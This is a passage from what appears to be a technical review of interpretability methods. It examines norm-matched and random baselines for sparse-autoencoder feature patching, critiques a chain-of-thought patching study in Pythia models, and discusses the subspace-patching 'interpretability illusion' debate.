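Zhang and colleagues made one comparison of this second kind, using a random group of six features in Gemma-2-9B. They shrank the patch of the six agreement features until its KL divergence matched the random group's, about 0.001. On the 25 of 34 inputs where this worked, the agreement features moved the logit difference by 0.730 on average and the random group by 0.098. The agreement features therefore affect the verb prediction much more for the same overall change in the output. But there was only one random group, and neither patch switched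 any answers at this strength, so the result doesn't show that the full-strength effect is specific to the agreement features.

### When dividing by the norm reverses a result

*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) gives an example in which the strength control determines which features look more important. The experiment ablated single features in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B and measured the KL divergence between the original and ablated outputs. It compared the least frequently firing tenth of the SAE's features with similarly rare features from an untrained, random dictionary.

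The typical ratio of the SAE features' effect to the random features' effect was 0.683 (95 per cent interval 0.459 to 0.961), so the trained features looked less important than random ones. Noël then divided each effect by the norm of the change the ablation made, using the same features and model runs, and the ratio became 1.687 (interval 1.171 to 2.498). The ratio rose by a factor of about 2.5, so ablating the random features probably made changes about 2.5 times as large as ablating the SAE features did.

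The second result is fairer, but it depends on how KL divergence grows with the size of a patch. If it grows with the square of the size, dividing by the norm still favours the random features, whose ablations are longer, and the trained features' real advantage is larger than 1.687. If it levels off for large patches, the division favours the trained features, which could explain some of their advantage. Shrinking the random features' ablations to the length of the trained features' and running the model again would avoid assuming how KL divergence grows with patch size.

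Patch length also varies with how often a feature fires. The median ablation length was 3.60 for the rarest tenth of features and 14.76 for the most frequent tenth. Once Noël accounted for length, firing frequency no longer predicted a feature's effect. Without this correction, the experiment would have appeared to show that common features matter more.

### Measuring at the same token

The size of an effect also depends on where the experimenter measures it. Many ablation studies test each feature at the token where it fires most strongly. That token depends on the SAE, so a study may test two SAEs' versions of the same feature at different places in the text.

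Noël measured how often this happens with six SAEs that differed in one training choice each. They started from the same random weights, so each feature number meant roughly the same thing in all six. A given feature fired most strongly on the same token in two of these SAEs only 13.9 per cent of the time in Gemma-2-2B and 11.3 per cent in Gemma-3-1B. The Gemma-2-2B figure is about four times the 3.5 per cent expected from choosing at random among the tokens where each feature fires.

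Agreement was higher among the SAEs that Google released for Gemma-2-2B. When Noël paired features with similar directions, the strongest token was the same in 30 to 48 per cent of pairs, depending on the SAEs. Even for near-duplicate features, with cosine similarities above 0.9, agreement was only 60.2 per cent. Agreement falls as the evaluation text grows, because more text adds candidate tokens. Among the six trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, it fell from 18.1 to 10.0 per cent as the text grew sixteenfold.

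Noël's remedy is to measure each feature at the same tokens in all six SAEs, using only tokens where the feature fires in every SAE and favouring those where the weakest of the six activations is high. Noël then calculated how much of the variation in measured effects seemed to come from feature-specific differences between the SAEs. With each SAE's own tokens, the share was 7.6 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and 11.9 per cent in Gemma-3-1B. With shared tokens, the shares for the same features fell to 0.0 per cent (too small to detect) and 2.4 per cent.

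Preferring tokens where all six SAEs fire strongly might itself produce agreement, so Noël tried a second rule without that preference. The share was again 0.0 per cent in Gemma-2-2B but 6.3 per cent in Gemma-3-1B, so the choice of tokens explains part of the improvement in the smaller model. The method also excludes features that don't fire at a common token in all six SAEs, which left only 55 per cent of the features in Gemma-2-2B and 35 per cent in Gemma-3-1B. The experiments tested ablation in two Gemma models, not donor swaps.

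In a donor swap, the prompt pair usually determines which tokens are patched, but the selected features may still change most at the subject of the sentence and the random ones at a preposition. Matching the patches' norms at each position corrects this, as long as both patches are non-zero at each token. The first token often needs separate treatment because its activation can be very unusual. Including it lowered the variance explained by one of Google's SAEs from 0.863 to −3.5, and one such token could dominate a norm computed over all tokens.

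Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, controlled for size and position together in image classifiers. They replaced the output of one block of the network with its average value, which is equivalent to adding a vector to the activation. For comparison, they added the same vector with its entries shuffled. The shuffled vector had the same length and was added at the same place, but it no longer corresponded to what the block had computed.

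In the smallest MambaVision model, the real and shuffled changes lowered accuracy almost equally. The 90 per cent interval for the average difference lay between −0.044 and 0.016 percentage points. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, really ablating a block lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled version did, so the test can detect an effect of content. The difference in MambaVision is small partly because removing a block lowers accuracy by only 0.34 points on average. When Kousar and Zia removed all blocks of one type at once, the damage was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the separate effects, far more than with shuffled changes. A set of components can therefore have a content-specific effect that tests of single components miss.

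### Random directions as a baseline

Shuffling the entries of a patch produces something close to a random direction, and random directions have often been too weak a baseline. The simplest kind is isotropic, meaning that every direction is equally likely, so most of its length falls outside the directions that affect the model's output. Suppose the later layers of a model respond to only 8 of the 768 dimensions of an activation. A random patch of length 10 would typically have a length of only about 1 within those 8, because 10 × √(8/768) ≈ 1.02. A feature patch of the same length that lay entirely within those 8 dimensions would move the activation about ten times as far along them.

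In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jack Lindsey reported a preliminary experiment of this kind on a four-layer model. He found that setting a single SAE feature to zero or doubling its strength generally harmed the model's predictions more than other changes of the same length. He noted that isotropic directions were arguably a weak baseline, since SAE features probably concentrate in the directions that matter more, and he added a stronger baseline.

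The same baseline had made SAEs look bad in another way. Replacing an activation in GPT-2 small with its SAE reconstruction changed the output much more than moving it the same distance in an isotropic random direction. Researchers called the reconstruction errors pathological, because SAEs appeared to lose exactly the information the model needed.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, tried a more realistic baseline. They moved a real activation towards random activations drawn with the same mean and covariance as real ones. This had much more effect than moving it in isotropic directions. Moving it towards another real activation had even more effect, which seemed to show that the model is especially sensitive to directions made of real features.

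Heimersheim and Mendel also found that real activations sit on plateaus. Rotating a real activation in a random direction hardly changed the output until the angle reached about 40 degrees, whereas rotating a random activation changed the output immediately. A possible explanation is that overlapping features in superposition constantly interfere with each other a little, so the model may have learned to suppress small disturbances as a form of error correction. They caution that the result may only show that GPT-2 behaves oddly on activations it never normally produces.

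Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, then found a flaw in the comparison of directions. Moving from an activation x towards a target y adds a multiple of y − x, which weakens everything x contains. The effect may come from this loss rather than from anything in y. They replaced the direction y − x with the difference between two other activations, y₁ − y₂, which leaves x in place. Moving in this direction had less effect on the output, and it no longer mattered much whether y₁ and y₂ were real activations or random ones with the right covariance. Heimersheim later added a note to the earlier post saying he was less confident in its result on sensitive directions.

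Under the new baseline, SAE reconstruction errors no longer look pathological in general. In GPT-2 small, they affected the output about as much as differences of the same length between random activations with the right covariance. The match was close at layer 6 but varied considerably at other layers. The errors can still do serious damage, as in the robot model whose success rate fell to zero.

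SAE features also lost some of their apparent advantage. Lee and Heimersheim added the directions of inactive features to activations at layer 6. Features from all the SAEs had more effect than isotropic directions, but only some had more effect than the better baseline. Features from SAEs with fewer active features per token had the largest effects. In a longer forum version, Lee (2024) points out that these features may simply align better with the directions along which activations vary most, in which case the model wouldn't be processing them differently from other directions.

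*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the activation can predict about half of an SAE's error vector and more than 90 per cent of its norm. Larger SAEs mostly do badly on the same contexts as smaller ones, so switching to a larger SAE may not help with a prompt that a small one reconstructs badly. The errors can also be large compared with a feature patch. If an SAE explains 86.3 per cent of the variance, as Google's did, its typical error is about 37 per cent as long as an activation's typical distance from the mean (√0.137 ≈ 0.37).

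Plateaus are a further reason to distrust effects per unit norm. If the output barely responds until a patch has a length of 5, a patch of length 4 will seem to have no effect, and the same patch scaled to length 8 may have a large one. The threshold may also depend on how the experimenter built the activation. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that activations assembled from SAE features lacked the plateaus that surround real activations, even when the combinations of features had realistic statistics. A feature swap, which also creates new combinations of features, may therefore behave differently from a whole-activation patch of the same size.

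A more realistic baseline can also be too similar to the direction under test. *SteerCheck* (2026) studies random directions for steering vectors, which are averages of differences between paired activations. One of its baselines gives each difference a random sign before averaging, which should cancel whatever the pairs have in common. But if all the differences were identical, the average would still point in the original direction or its opposite, but with a smaller norm. Rescaling it to the original norm would restore the full effect in about half the draws. Experimenters should therefore check the cosine similarity between the random directions and the real one, as well as their norms.

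### Choosing a control

The most direct way to test whether selected features matter more than random ones is to compare them with random sets whose decoded patches already have about the same norm, so that little or no rescaling is needed. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* does this when it ablates the features that a model uses both with and without written-out reasoning. Ablating random sets with a similar norm barely lowered the probability of the answer, while ablating the shared features lowered it much more. But ablating the same number of the strongest features had a slightly larger effect than ablating the shared ones, so ranking by strength alone would have worked about as well.

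If the selected features are the strongest ones on a prompt, there may be no equally large set of remaining features that produces as long a patch. The experimenter then has to rescale, and shrinking the longer patch is usually safer than stretching the shorter one. When Zhang and colleagues extended their search to match more of the constructed patches, the newly matched ones needed a median α between 2.3 and 3.0. They warn that values this large may push activations outside their usual range. However, a patch that switches the answer at full strength may do nothing if shrinking leaves it on a plateau.

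If the swap covers several tokens, matching the norm at each position is better than matching only the total norm, which lets a random set put most of its length at tokens that don't matter. At a single token, the two methods are the same. Random directions used instead of random features should have the covariance of real activations and involve the same kind of subtraction as the patch. A patch that only adds a feature is comparable to Lee and Heimersheim's difference between two other activations. A donor swap that switches off many of the recipient's features is closer to a move towards another activation, which also removes part of the original.

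KL matching suits the narrower claim that a patch is selective, meaning that it moves the answer more than another patch that changes the overall output equally. It is a poor main test of whether features are influential, because an influential patch changes the output more and KL matching shrinks it as a result.

The least arbitrary option is to run the selected and random patches at several strengths α, say from 0.25 to 2, and plot the effect on the logit difference against the norm and the KL divergence in separate plots. If the selected features have the larger effect across the whole range on both plots, the choice of control doesn't matter. If this holds only at some strengths or on one plot, the experimenter has to specify which. The results should include the unscaled effects and the number of inputs that a control failed to match, because those inputs often have the largest differences.

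## A worked case: chain-of-thought features and the correct answer

Language models often do better on multi-step problems when the prompt leads them to write out their reasoning, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. It isn't clear how closely the written steps match what the model computes. In *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) studied this with feature patching, copying SAE features from a prompt with worked examples into a prompt without them. The correct answer became more probable in one of their two models, but in that model randomly chosen features often worked better than the selected ones. Chen et al. conclude that the useful information is spread over many features. Another possibility is that much of the gain comes from the patching procedure itself.

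### The experiment

The problems come from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems. Each recipient prompt contains only one problem. The matching donor prompt contains the same problem after a fixed set of three others with step-by-step solutions. Chen and colleagues ran both prompts through Pythia-70M, which has 6 layers, and Pythia-2.8B, which has 32.

They patched the residual stream at layer 2, at the final prompt token. They chose an early layer because Cunningham and colleagues had found SAE features easier to interpret there than deeper in the model. For each model, they trained one SAE on activations from the donor prompts and another on activations from the recipient prompts, with dictionary ratios of 4 and 8. If the ratio is the number of features divided by the activation's dimension, as is usual, the dictionaries for Pythia-2.8B have 10,240 and 20,480 features.

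For each problem, they swapped the K features whose strengths differed most between the two codes. The score was the change in the log-probability of the correct answer, compared with the unpatched recipient. K doubles from 1 to 256 in the published paper, and from 2 to 128 in the preprint and in Chen's earlier thesis. Each condition used up to 1,000 pairs. These are the approximate changes they describe:

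| Model | Dictionary ratio | At K = 2 | At larger K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 4 | above 2.5 | falls to 1.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 8 | above 3.2 | falls to 2.4 |
| Pythia-70M | 4 | no gain | falls to −8 |
| Pythia-70M | 8 | below 0 | −3 at the lowest |

A gain of 2.5 makes the correct answer about 12 times as probable, and a gain of 3.2 about 25 times. With K fixed at 20, most problems showed a gain in Pythia-2.8B. In Pythia-70M, gains and losses were about equally common, and some were as large as 30.

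The paper reports p < 0.001 for the patching effects but doesn't name the test. A test of whether the average change differs from zero would not show whether Top-K differs from Random-K.

The paper gives one example for the random baseline in Pythia-2.8B, in which the model's "confidence in generating correct answers improves from 1.2 to 4.3". These numbers can't be probabilities, which never exceed 1, or log-probabilities, which never exceed 0. They may be the gains from Top-K and Random-K at some value of K, but the paper doesn't say.

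### Information spread over many features

Chen and colleagues argue that the worked examples activate many features moderately. Ranking by difference in strength selects the few features with the largest differences and misses these supporting features, while a random draw is more likely to include some of them. They connect this to their finding that, with worked examples in the prompt, more of Pythia-2.8B's activation values were close to zero and the number of neurons involved varied more from feature to feature.

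GPT-3.5 also described 50 features from each SAE and predicted when each would fire. In Pythia-2.8B, the average correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.056 for the worked-example SAE and −0.013 for the other (p = 0.004). The difference is statistically significant, but a correlation of 0.056 means the descriptions had almost no predictive value. In Pythia-70M, the averages were 0.018 and 0.016.

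This ranking plausibly misses important features. But if the information were spread across many features, the curve should rise as K grows, because each additional feature would add a little more of it. In Pythia-2.8B, the curve peaks at K = 2 and then falls. Chen's thesis draws two conclusions that seem incompatible. It concludes from the high start of the curve that the top few features have a strong causal effect, and from the random baseline that no small set of top features explains the gain.

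### What the start of the curve includes

The thesis gives the formula for the patched activation. It is the decoder matrix multiplied by the edited code, with nothing added back, so the patch discards the error term. The baseline is the model's log-probability before any patching. Neither the thesis nor the paper reports a no-swap control. Each reported gain is therefore the sum of two parts:

gain(K) = [log P(K swapped) − log P(none swapped)] + [log P(none swapped) − log P(unpatched)]

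The left bracket is the effect of swapping features. The right bracket is the effect of replacing the activation with its reconstruction, and it is the same at every K. The first point the thesis measures is K = 2, so the jump it describes there is relative to the unpatched model and includes the entire right bracket.

The difference between two points on the same curve doesn't depend on the missing control, because the right bracket cancels. From K = 2 to the largest K, the gain in Pythia-2.8B falls by about 0.7 with the smaller dictionary and 0.8 with the larger one, so swapping in more donor features made the correct answer less likely. Whether the top two features helped depends entirely on the size of the right bracket.

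Reconstruction usually makes a model perform worse, as Cunningham and colleagues found at this layer of Pythia-70M. The losses in Pythia-70M fit that pattern, but the gains in Pythia-2.8B need another explanation. One possibility is that the correct answer starts out so improbable that almost any disturbance makes it more likely.

A log-probability can't exceed 0, so an answer that gained 30 in Pythia-70M started at −30 or lower, a probability of less than one in ten trillion. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a model that guessed completely at random would give a two-token answer a log-probability of about −21.6. Breaking the model so badly that it guessed at random would therefore raise a two-token answer from −30 by more than 8. The same thing may have happened on a smaller scale in Pythia-2.8B, but the paper doesn't report starting values for that model.

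Chen and colleagues also ran the reverse swap, copying features from the bare problem into the worked-example run, which should remove useful information. In Pythia-70M with the larger dictionary, this raised the correct answer's log-probability by about 3 at K = 2, and the gain settled near 1 at K = 128. Like the curve for Pythia-2.8B, this one starts high and then declines, even though the donor run here has no worked examples. They take the high start as a sign that the first few features support step-by-step reasoning, but a gain from reconstruction would explain it more simply.

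The paper's account of the reverse swap in Pythia-2.8B is inconsistent. It says that the curve for the larger dictionary gradually rises, and takes this to show that the worked-example run is getting worse. But by the paper's own score, a rising curve means that the correct answer is becoming more probable.

### Copying between two dictionaries

The thesis's method copies strengths by feature number, so feature 17 in the recipient's code receives the strength of feature 17 in the donor's code. But the two codes come from separately trained SAEs, where the same number can refer to unrelated directions, and neither the thesis nor the paper describes a step for matching features between the two SAEs. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* makes the same criticism, that the activations of the two SAEs aren't directly comparable.

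The paper refers to "the SAE encoder" in the singular when it describes the patch, so one SAE may have encoded both prompts. If the two SAEs started training from the same random weights, their feature numbering might partly agree. Checking the code that Chen and colleagues released could settle both points.

If the two sets of features are numbered differently, the ranking has little to do with worked examples. A large difference at feature number 17 then means only that one of two unrelated features is strong. Swapping the top-ranked entries would replace the recipient's strongest features with arbitrary directions. This should do more damage as K grows, which matches the falling curves in Pythia-2.8B.

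### Where the random features came from

The paper describes the random baseline in two ways. In the description of the set-up, the K features are "uniformly sampled from the full dictionary", but in the results section they are randomly sampled "CoT-activated features", meaning those active on the worked-example prompt. The thesis contains the same discrepancy. The explanation of why Random-K did better depends on which pool was used.

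If the features were drawn from the full dictionary, most small draws would change nothing. Even if 500 of the 10,240 features differed between the codes, about 90 per cent of draws at K = 2 would contain none of them. Random-K would then mostly be a no-swap control, and its large gains would measure the effect of reconstruction. Moderately active features couldn't explain those gains, because small draws would almost never include any.

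A made-up example shows that this could produce the reported pattern without any helpful features. Suppose reconstruction alone raises the log-probability by 2.6, 50 of the 10,240 features differ between the codes, and swapping each of them lowers it by 0.016:

| K | 2 | 20 | 50 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K gain | 2.57 | 2.28 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Random-K gain | 2.60 | 2.60 | 2.60 | 2.59 |

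The Top-K curve starts above 2.5, falls to 1.8 and levels off, and Random-K is higher throughout. Every swapped feature in this example makes the answer less probable. The published curves are consistent with the same thing happening in Pythia-2.8B, but the example doesn't show that it did.

If the random features instead came from those active on the worked-example prompt, the draws would change the code and the paper's explanation would be possible. Both methods could then add features that the donor uses or change their strength, but Random-K would never switch off a feature that only the recipient uses, as Top-K does. The random patches would also tend to be smaller, since Top-K picks the largest changes by definition. Random-K might therefore do better because it disturbs the recipient less, which an experimenter could check by matching the patches' norms.

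### What else differs between the prompts

The worked-example prompt adds both three solved problems and their step-by-step reasoning to the bare problem, so the swap can't separate the effect of seeing solved problems from the effect of seeing them solved step by step. A donor prompt with the same three problems and only their final answers would separate the two.

The final tokens probably differ as well. According to the thesis, the worked-example prompt puts the problem between "Q:" and "A:", and the other prompt contains only the problem. If so, the donor's activation comes from the colon after "A", and the recipient's comes from the last character of the question. At layer 2, an activation still depends heavily on its own token, so the largest differences between the codes could easily reflect punctuation or a prediction that an answer comes next.

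The experimenters also record these activations before the model has written any reasoning. The activations come from the end of the prompt, after only a few of Pythia-2.8B's 32 layers, so they are unlikely to contain a worked-out solution. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their patches cover only the final token and can't trace how the effect develops over the reasoning steps.

A more serious possibility is that the 256-token limit truncated some prompts. The thesis says that the experiments avoided truncation, "subject only to a maximum input length", and gives 256 tokens as an example. It doesn't state how long the worked-example prompts are. If the new problem takes 60 tokens, each of the three examples has about 65 tokens for its question and detailed solution. That is little room for a GSM8K example, so some prompts probably exceeded the limit, but this is an inference from the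 numbers.

The effect of truncation would depend on which end the software cut. Tokenizers usually remove tokens from the end by default. If the three examples alone filled the 256 tokens, the donor prompt would not include the problem, and its final token would be the same for all 1,000 pairs. The donor's activation would then be one fixed vector with no information about the problem. Printing the last ten tokens of a few prompts would show whether this happened.

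### The runs that would decide

The no-swap control is the most important missing experiment, and it needs one extra run per pair for each SAE. If reconstruction alone leaves the correct answer's log-probability unchanged, the gain of 2.5 at K = 2 comes from the swapped features. If reconstruction alone raises the log-probability by 2.5 or more, the swapped features contributed nothing or reduced the gain. An increase between 0 and 2.5 would mean that both contributed.

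Three other runs would test what any remaining gain consists of:

| Run | Expected if the features carry information about the problem | Expected if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Encode both prompts with one SAE and keep the error term | The gain remains | The gain mostly disappears, unless it reflects format |
| Take the donor features from a different problem | The gain shrinks | The gain stays the same |
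| Score wrong numbers of the same length too | The correct answer gains more | All the numbers gain about equally |

The last run matters because Chen and colleagues score only the correct answer. A patch that makes the model more likely to continue with any number would make the correct one more likely too. The paper reports no accuracy for either model, so it is unclear how often the correct answer became probable enough for the model to give it.

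### Removing the features that both passes share

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, published in September 2026, also uses SAE features to study chain-of-thought reasoning, and GSM8K is one of its four datasets. The model answers each question once directly and once after writing its own reasoning. The researchers use the same SAE to compare the activations at the answer position in the two passes, and keep only questions on which the two answers agree. They then subtract the features active in both passes from the direct-answer activation and measure the drop in the answer's probability. According to their formula, this subtraction keeps the SAE's error term.

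They compare this with four other ablations, each using as many random features as there are shared ones, except where they match the norm instead:

- **A** removes features active in only one of the two passes.
- **B** removes features active only in the direct pass.
- **C** draws from the same features as B, but aims for the same norm as the shared set.
- **D** removes the shared features and additional features from the direct pass.

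On GSM8K, the average drops in probability across layers were:

| Model | Shared features | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.037 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.160 | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.034 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.169 | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.066 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.124 | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.123 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.031 |

The researchers describe the effects of the random controls as close to zero. This is fair for the Gemma models but less so for the others. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, control B had more than half the effect of the shared features. The contrast between the shared features and the controls is larger on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. There, removing the shared features from Qwen3-8B lowered the answer's probability by 0.924, while removing the controls lowered it by 0.14 to 0.18.

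The controls on the multiple-choice datasets sometimes have too few features to draw from. In Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy, an average of 13.5 features are shared and only 5.2 are active in the direct pass alone, so controls B and C can't match the shared set in number and probably can't match it in norm either. The control pools are larger on GSM8K, and in four of the five models they contain more features than the shared set. Control A has a different weakness. About half the features in its pool are active only after written reasoning, so removing them from the direct pass should do nothing.

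Condition D tests whether the shared features account for the whole effect. On GSM8K, removing the additional features changed the drop by at most 0.039. The researchers call this negligible, but for both Gemma models the change is about 30 per cent of the shared features' effect.

In another check, the researchers removed from the direct pass the features that are active only after written reasoning. These features have a strength of zero in that pass, so by the formula the effect of removing them must be exactly zero, but the reported averages range from 0.008 to 0.096. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K the average is 0.081, about as large as the effect of the random controls and nearly half that of the shared features. One possible explanation is that the code ablates features from the SAE's reconstruction, as a figure caption in the paper says, instead of from the original activation. If so, this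 study would also need a no-swap control.

Even with perfect controls, these results couldn't confirm or refute those of Chen and colleagues, because ablating a feature and swapping it can have very different effects. The ablation tests whether the direct answer depends on features that also appear after reasoning, while the swap tests whether features from a worked-example prompt can improve a direct answer.

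One experiment in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* bears on the rival explanation of the patch-curve. The researchers replaced the direct-answer activation with the decoded shared features, discarding all other features and the error term. In 8 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, the model's answer became more probable on average than in the unmodified run. The researchers suggest that the discarded features had been interfering. Replacing an activation with a partial reconstruction can therefore raise an answer's probability without a donor. The experiment measured the probability of the model's own answer, which may not be correct, so the same gain need not occur in Pythia-2.8B.

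### Whether "reasoning" features respond to wording

Even a well-controlled patch would not show what the swapped features represent. Text with step-by-step solutions contains words such as "therefore" and "let's" more often than other text, so a feature that responds to these words would look like a reasoning feature when the two are compared. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (January 2026), Ma, Liang and colleagues tested features chosen by such comparisons, citing the work of Chen and colleagues as an example.

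In six open models, they compared each feature's strongest activation in passages of written reasoning with its strongest activation in general web text. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features with the largest standardised difference. They then took a few of the tokens that each feature responded to most and inserted them into the web text, for example by adding three at the start or scattering three through the passage.

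Between 45 and 90 per cent of the selected features became more active by at least 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect, depending on the combination. In the three main models, between 23 and 66 per cent showed a large effect, of at least 0.8 standard deviations. Ma and colleagues classified each feature by its strongest response across several ways of inserting the tokens, which makes a positive result more likely. They also compared the altered text with the original. Inserting the same number of unrelated words would have shown how much of the response came from disrupting the passage.

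For features that didn't respond to inserted tokens, a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, searched for counterexamples for up to ten rounds per feature. It generated a hypothesis about what the feature detected, then wrote text without reasoning that should activate the feature and paraphrases of real reasoning that should not. Text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it reached at least half of the feature's maximum activation on the reasoning passages, and a paraphrase counted if it stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. One counterexample was a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that began with "Okay, the biggest issue". Many features responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal academic phrasing.

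None of the 248 features examined this way met the paper's definition of a genuine reasoning feature. The definition is strict, and a persistent search may find exceptions for almost any feature. Running the same search on a feature known to track reasoning would show whether any feature can pass, but it isn't obvious where to find such a feature.

Ma and colleagues also strengthened three of the features in Gemma-3-12B. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, fell from 37.9 per cent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 per cent for the three features. They describe the results as minimal changes or degradations, but 13.6 per cent is well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The intervention probably damaged the model's output in general. Without a random direction of the same length for comparison, the test is weak evidence of what these features do.

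Most of this evidence concerns when features fire, not how they affect the answer, and it comes from middle and late layers. Ma and colleagues avoided early layers because those mostly process individual words. Layer 2 of Pythia-2.8B is therefore an unpromising place to look for reasoning, and the features swapped there are probably at least as sensitive to wording as the ones Ma and colleagues tested.

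They also give a mathematical reason why SAEs might capture wording better than reasoning. Suppose an activation consists of a fixed cue, such as the direction for "wait", and a reasoning component that varies between passages and is spread over many directions. The SAE's sparsity penalty reduces every feature's strength by a fixed amount and sets weak features to zero. If the cue has strength 1 and the penalty subtracts 0.2, the cue keeps a strength of 0.8, or 64 per cent of its squared length. If the reasoning component also has a typical length of 1 but is spread over 100 directions, its strength along each is typically only 0.1. Most of these strengths are below 0.2 and become zero, so the SAE keeps only about 1 per cent of the component's squared length.

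The model is highly simplified, and Ma and colleagues use it only to motivate their tests. They note that their results don't rule out reasoning information spread across many features, which is what Chen and colleagues believe they found. But if the information is spread as thinly as in this model, most of it ends up in the error term, which the patch Chen and colleagues describe discards.

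## Errors that random-feature baselines do not catch

A random-feature baseline tests whether the choice of features matters, but not how a patch produces its effect or whether the SAE's training contributed to it. A patch can therefore beat every random set of equal size and still support a false conclusion.

### The subspace illusion

The best-studied case involves patching along a single direction. If v is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

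h_patched = h_recipient + (v · h_donor − v · h_recipient) v

This gives the recipient the donor's value along v and leaves everything at right angles to v alone.

Suppose only the second coordinate of a two-dimensional activation affects later layers. The first coordinate is 4 on the donor and −4 on the recipient, while the second is 0 on every ordinary input. The model computes its answer elsewhere in the network. In the recipient's run, the logit difference in favour of the donor's answer is −3 plus the second coordinate.

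| Patch | Resulting activation | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−4, 0) | −3 |
| First coordinate | (4, 0) | −3 |
| Second coordinate | (−4, 0) | −3 |
| Whole activation | (4, 0) | −3 |
| Along (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 4) | 1 |

Only the diagonal patch switches the answer. The two runs differ by 5.66 along the diagonal, and adding that difference raises both coordinates by 4. The difference comes entirely from the coordinate that later layers ignore, but the patch moves half of it into the coordinate they read.

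Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda call this effect an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They call the first coordinate causally disconnected and the second dormant. If the runs differ by d along the disconnected direction, a patch along a direction at an angle α to it changes the dormant coordinate by d · cos α · sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees.

Comparing this result with random directions would make it look more convincing. An MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, so a random direction typically has a component of about 0.018 along any given direction. With d = 8, as in the example, patching a random direction would change the activation along the dormant direction by about 8 × 0.018² ≈ 0.003, compared with 4 for patching the diagonal.

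The researchers found such a direction in GPT-2 small using distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it changes the output as intended. The donor and recipient were two-name sentences that differed only in which name came first. A successful patch makes the model prefer the wrong name. They patched the last token, in the layer-8 MLP and in the residual stream after layer 8:

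| Patch | Fall in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part later layers ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the original answer, but patching one direction inside it removed nearly half the logit difference. Removing the part of that direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero eliminated most of the effect. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in the equivalent test. It also matched the known circuit, because the heads that reduce the name movers' attention to the wrong name write to it.

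In a further test, they gave the MLP random weights, trained a new direction on its activations, and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This lowered the logit difference more than the original direction had. The direction therefore seems to exist because of the MLP's position in the network, regardless of what the MLP has learned.

The researchers expect the illusion wherever an unused MLP lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP reads the residual stream, so its neurons usually reflect the information passing through. It also has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so some combination of neurons can produce almost any output that the later component would respond to. DAS only has to combine a direction that reflects the information with one that affects the later component. A patch in the residual stream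 is safer because no other route carries the same information around it.

They found the same pattern when they changed facts in GPT-2 XL, and they proved that each such patch has an equivalent edit to the MLP's weights. Researchers can therefore change a fact by editing a layer that doesn't store it.

### The reply and the remaining dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to both the test and the word "illusion". Geiger is also an author of the Makelov et al. paper.

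Their main argument uses a small network from the original paper. An input x produces three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second plus the third. The first value is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant because it is always 0, and the third carries the signal. With a recipient input of 1 and a donor input of 5, patching the third value gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along the diagonal of the first two values gives (3, 2, 1) and also an output of 5.

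Wu and colleagues then apply the test from GPT-2 to the third value, which everyone agrees is the faithful choice. The part of that direction that the output weights act on is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this part alone gives an output of 1.8, or 20 per cent of the original effect, so the faithful direction fails the test.

The same calculation for the diagonal gives 2.6, or 40 per cent, so the test favours the illusory direction here. Wu and colleagues add that rescaling the remaining part to length 1, as the original code does, would make the faithful direction look even worse. In this network, rescaling instead removes the difference between the two directions. The output depends on only one direction, so both rescaled parts point along it and both patches give the full output of 5.

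GPT-2's MLP is less extreme because its output weights use 768 of its 3,072 dimensions, but a direction that loses most of its effect in this test still isn't necessarily illusory. Copying the first two hidden values in full distinguishes the directions, because it leaves the output at 1. The equivalent check in GPT-2 is to patch the whole MLP activation. This can also mislead, since a faithful direction may have more effect than the whole activation if other parts of the activation counteract it.

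Wu and colleagues also consider the experimental evidence weak. They regard flipping 4.2 per cent of predictions as a failure to find anything, since DAS reached about 85 per cent in their own work on another model. They point out that a fall in the logit difference can sound large when little has changed, as when lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the log-odds. But the average logit difference in the GPT-2 result was about 3.3, so a fall of 46.7 per cent is about 1.5 logits, which changes the odds almost fivefold.

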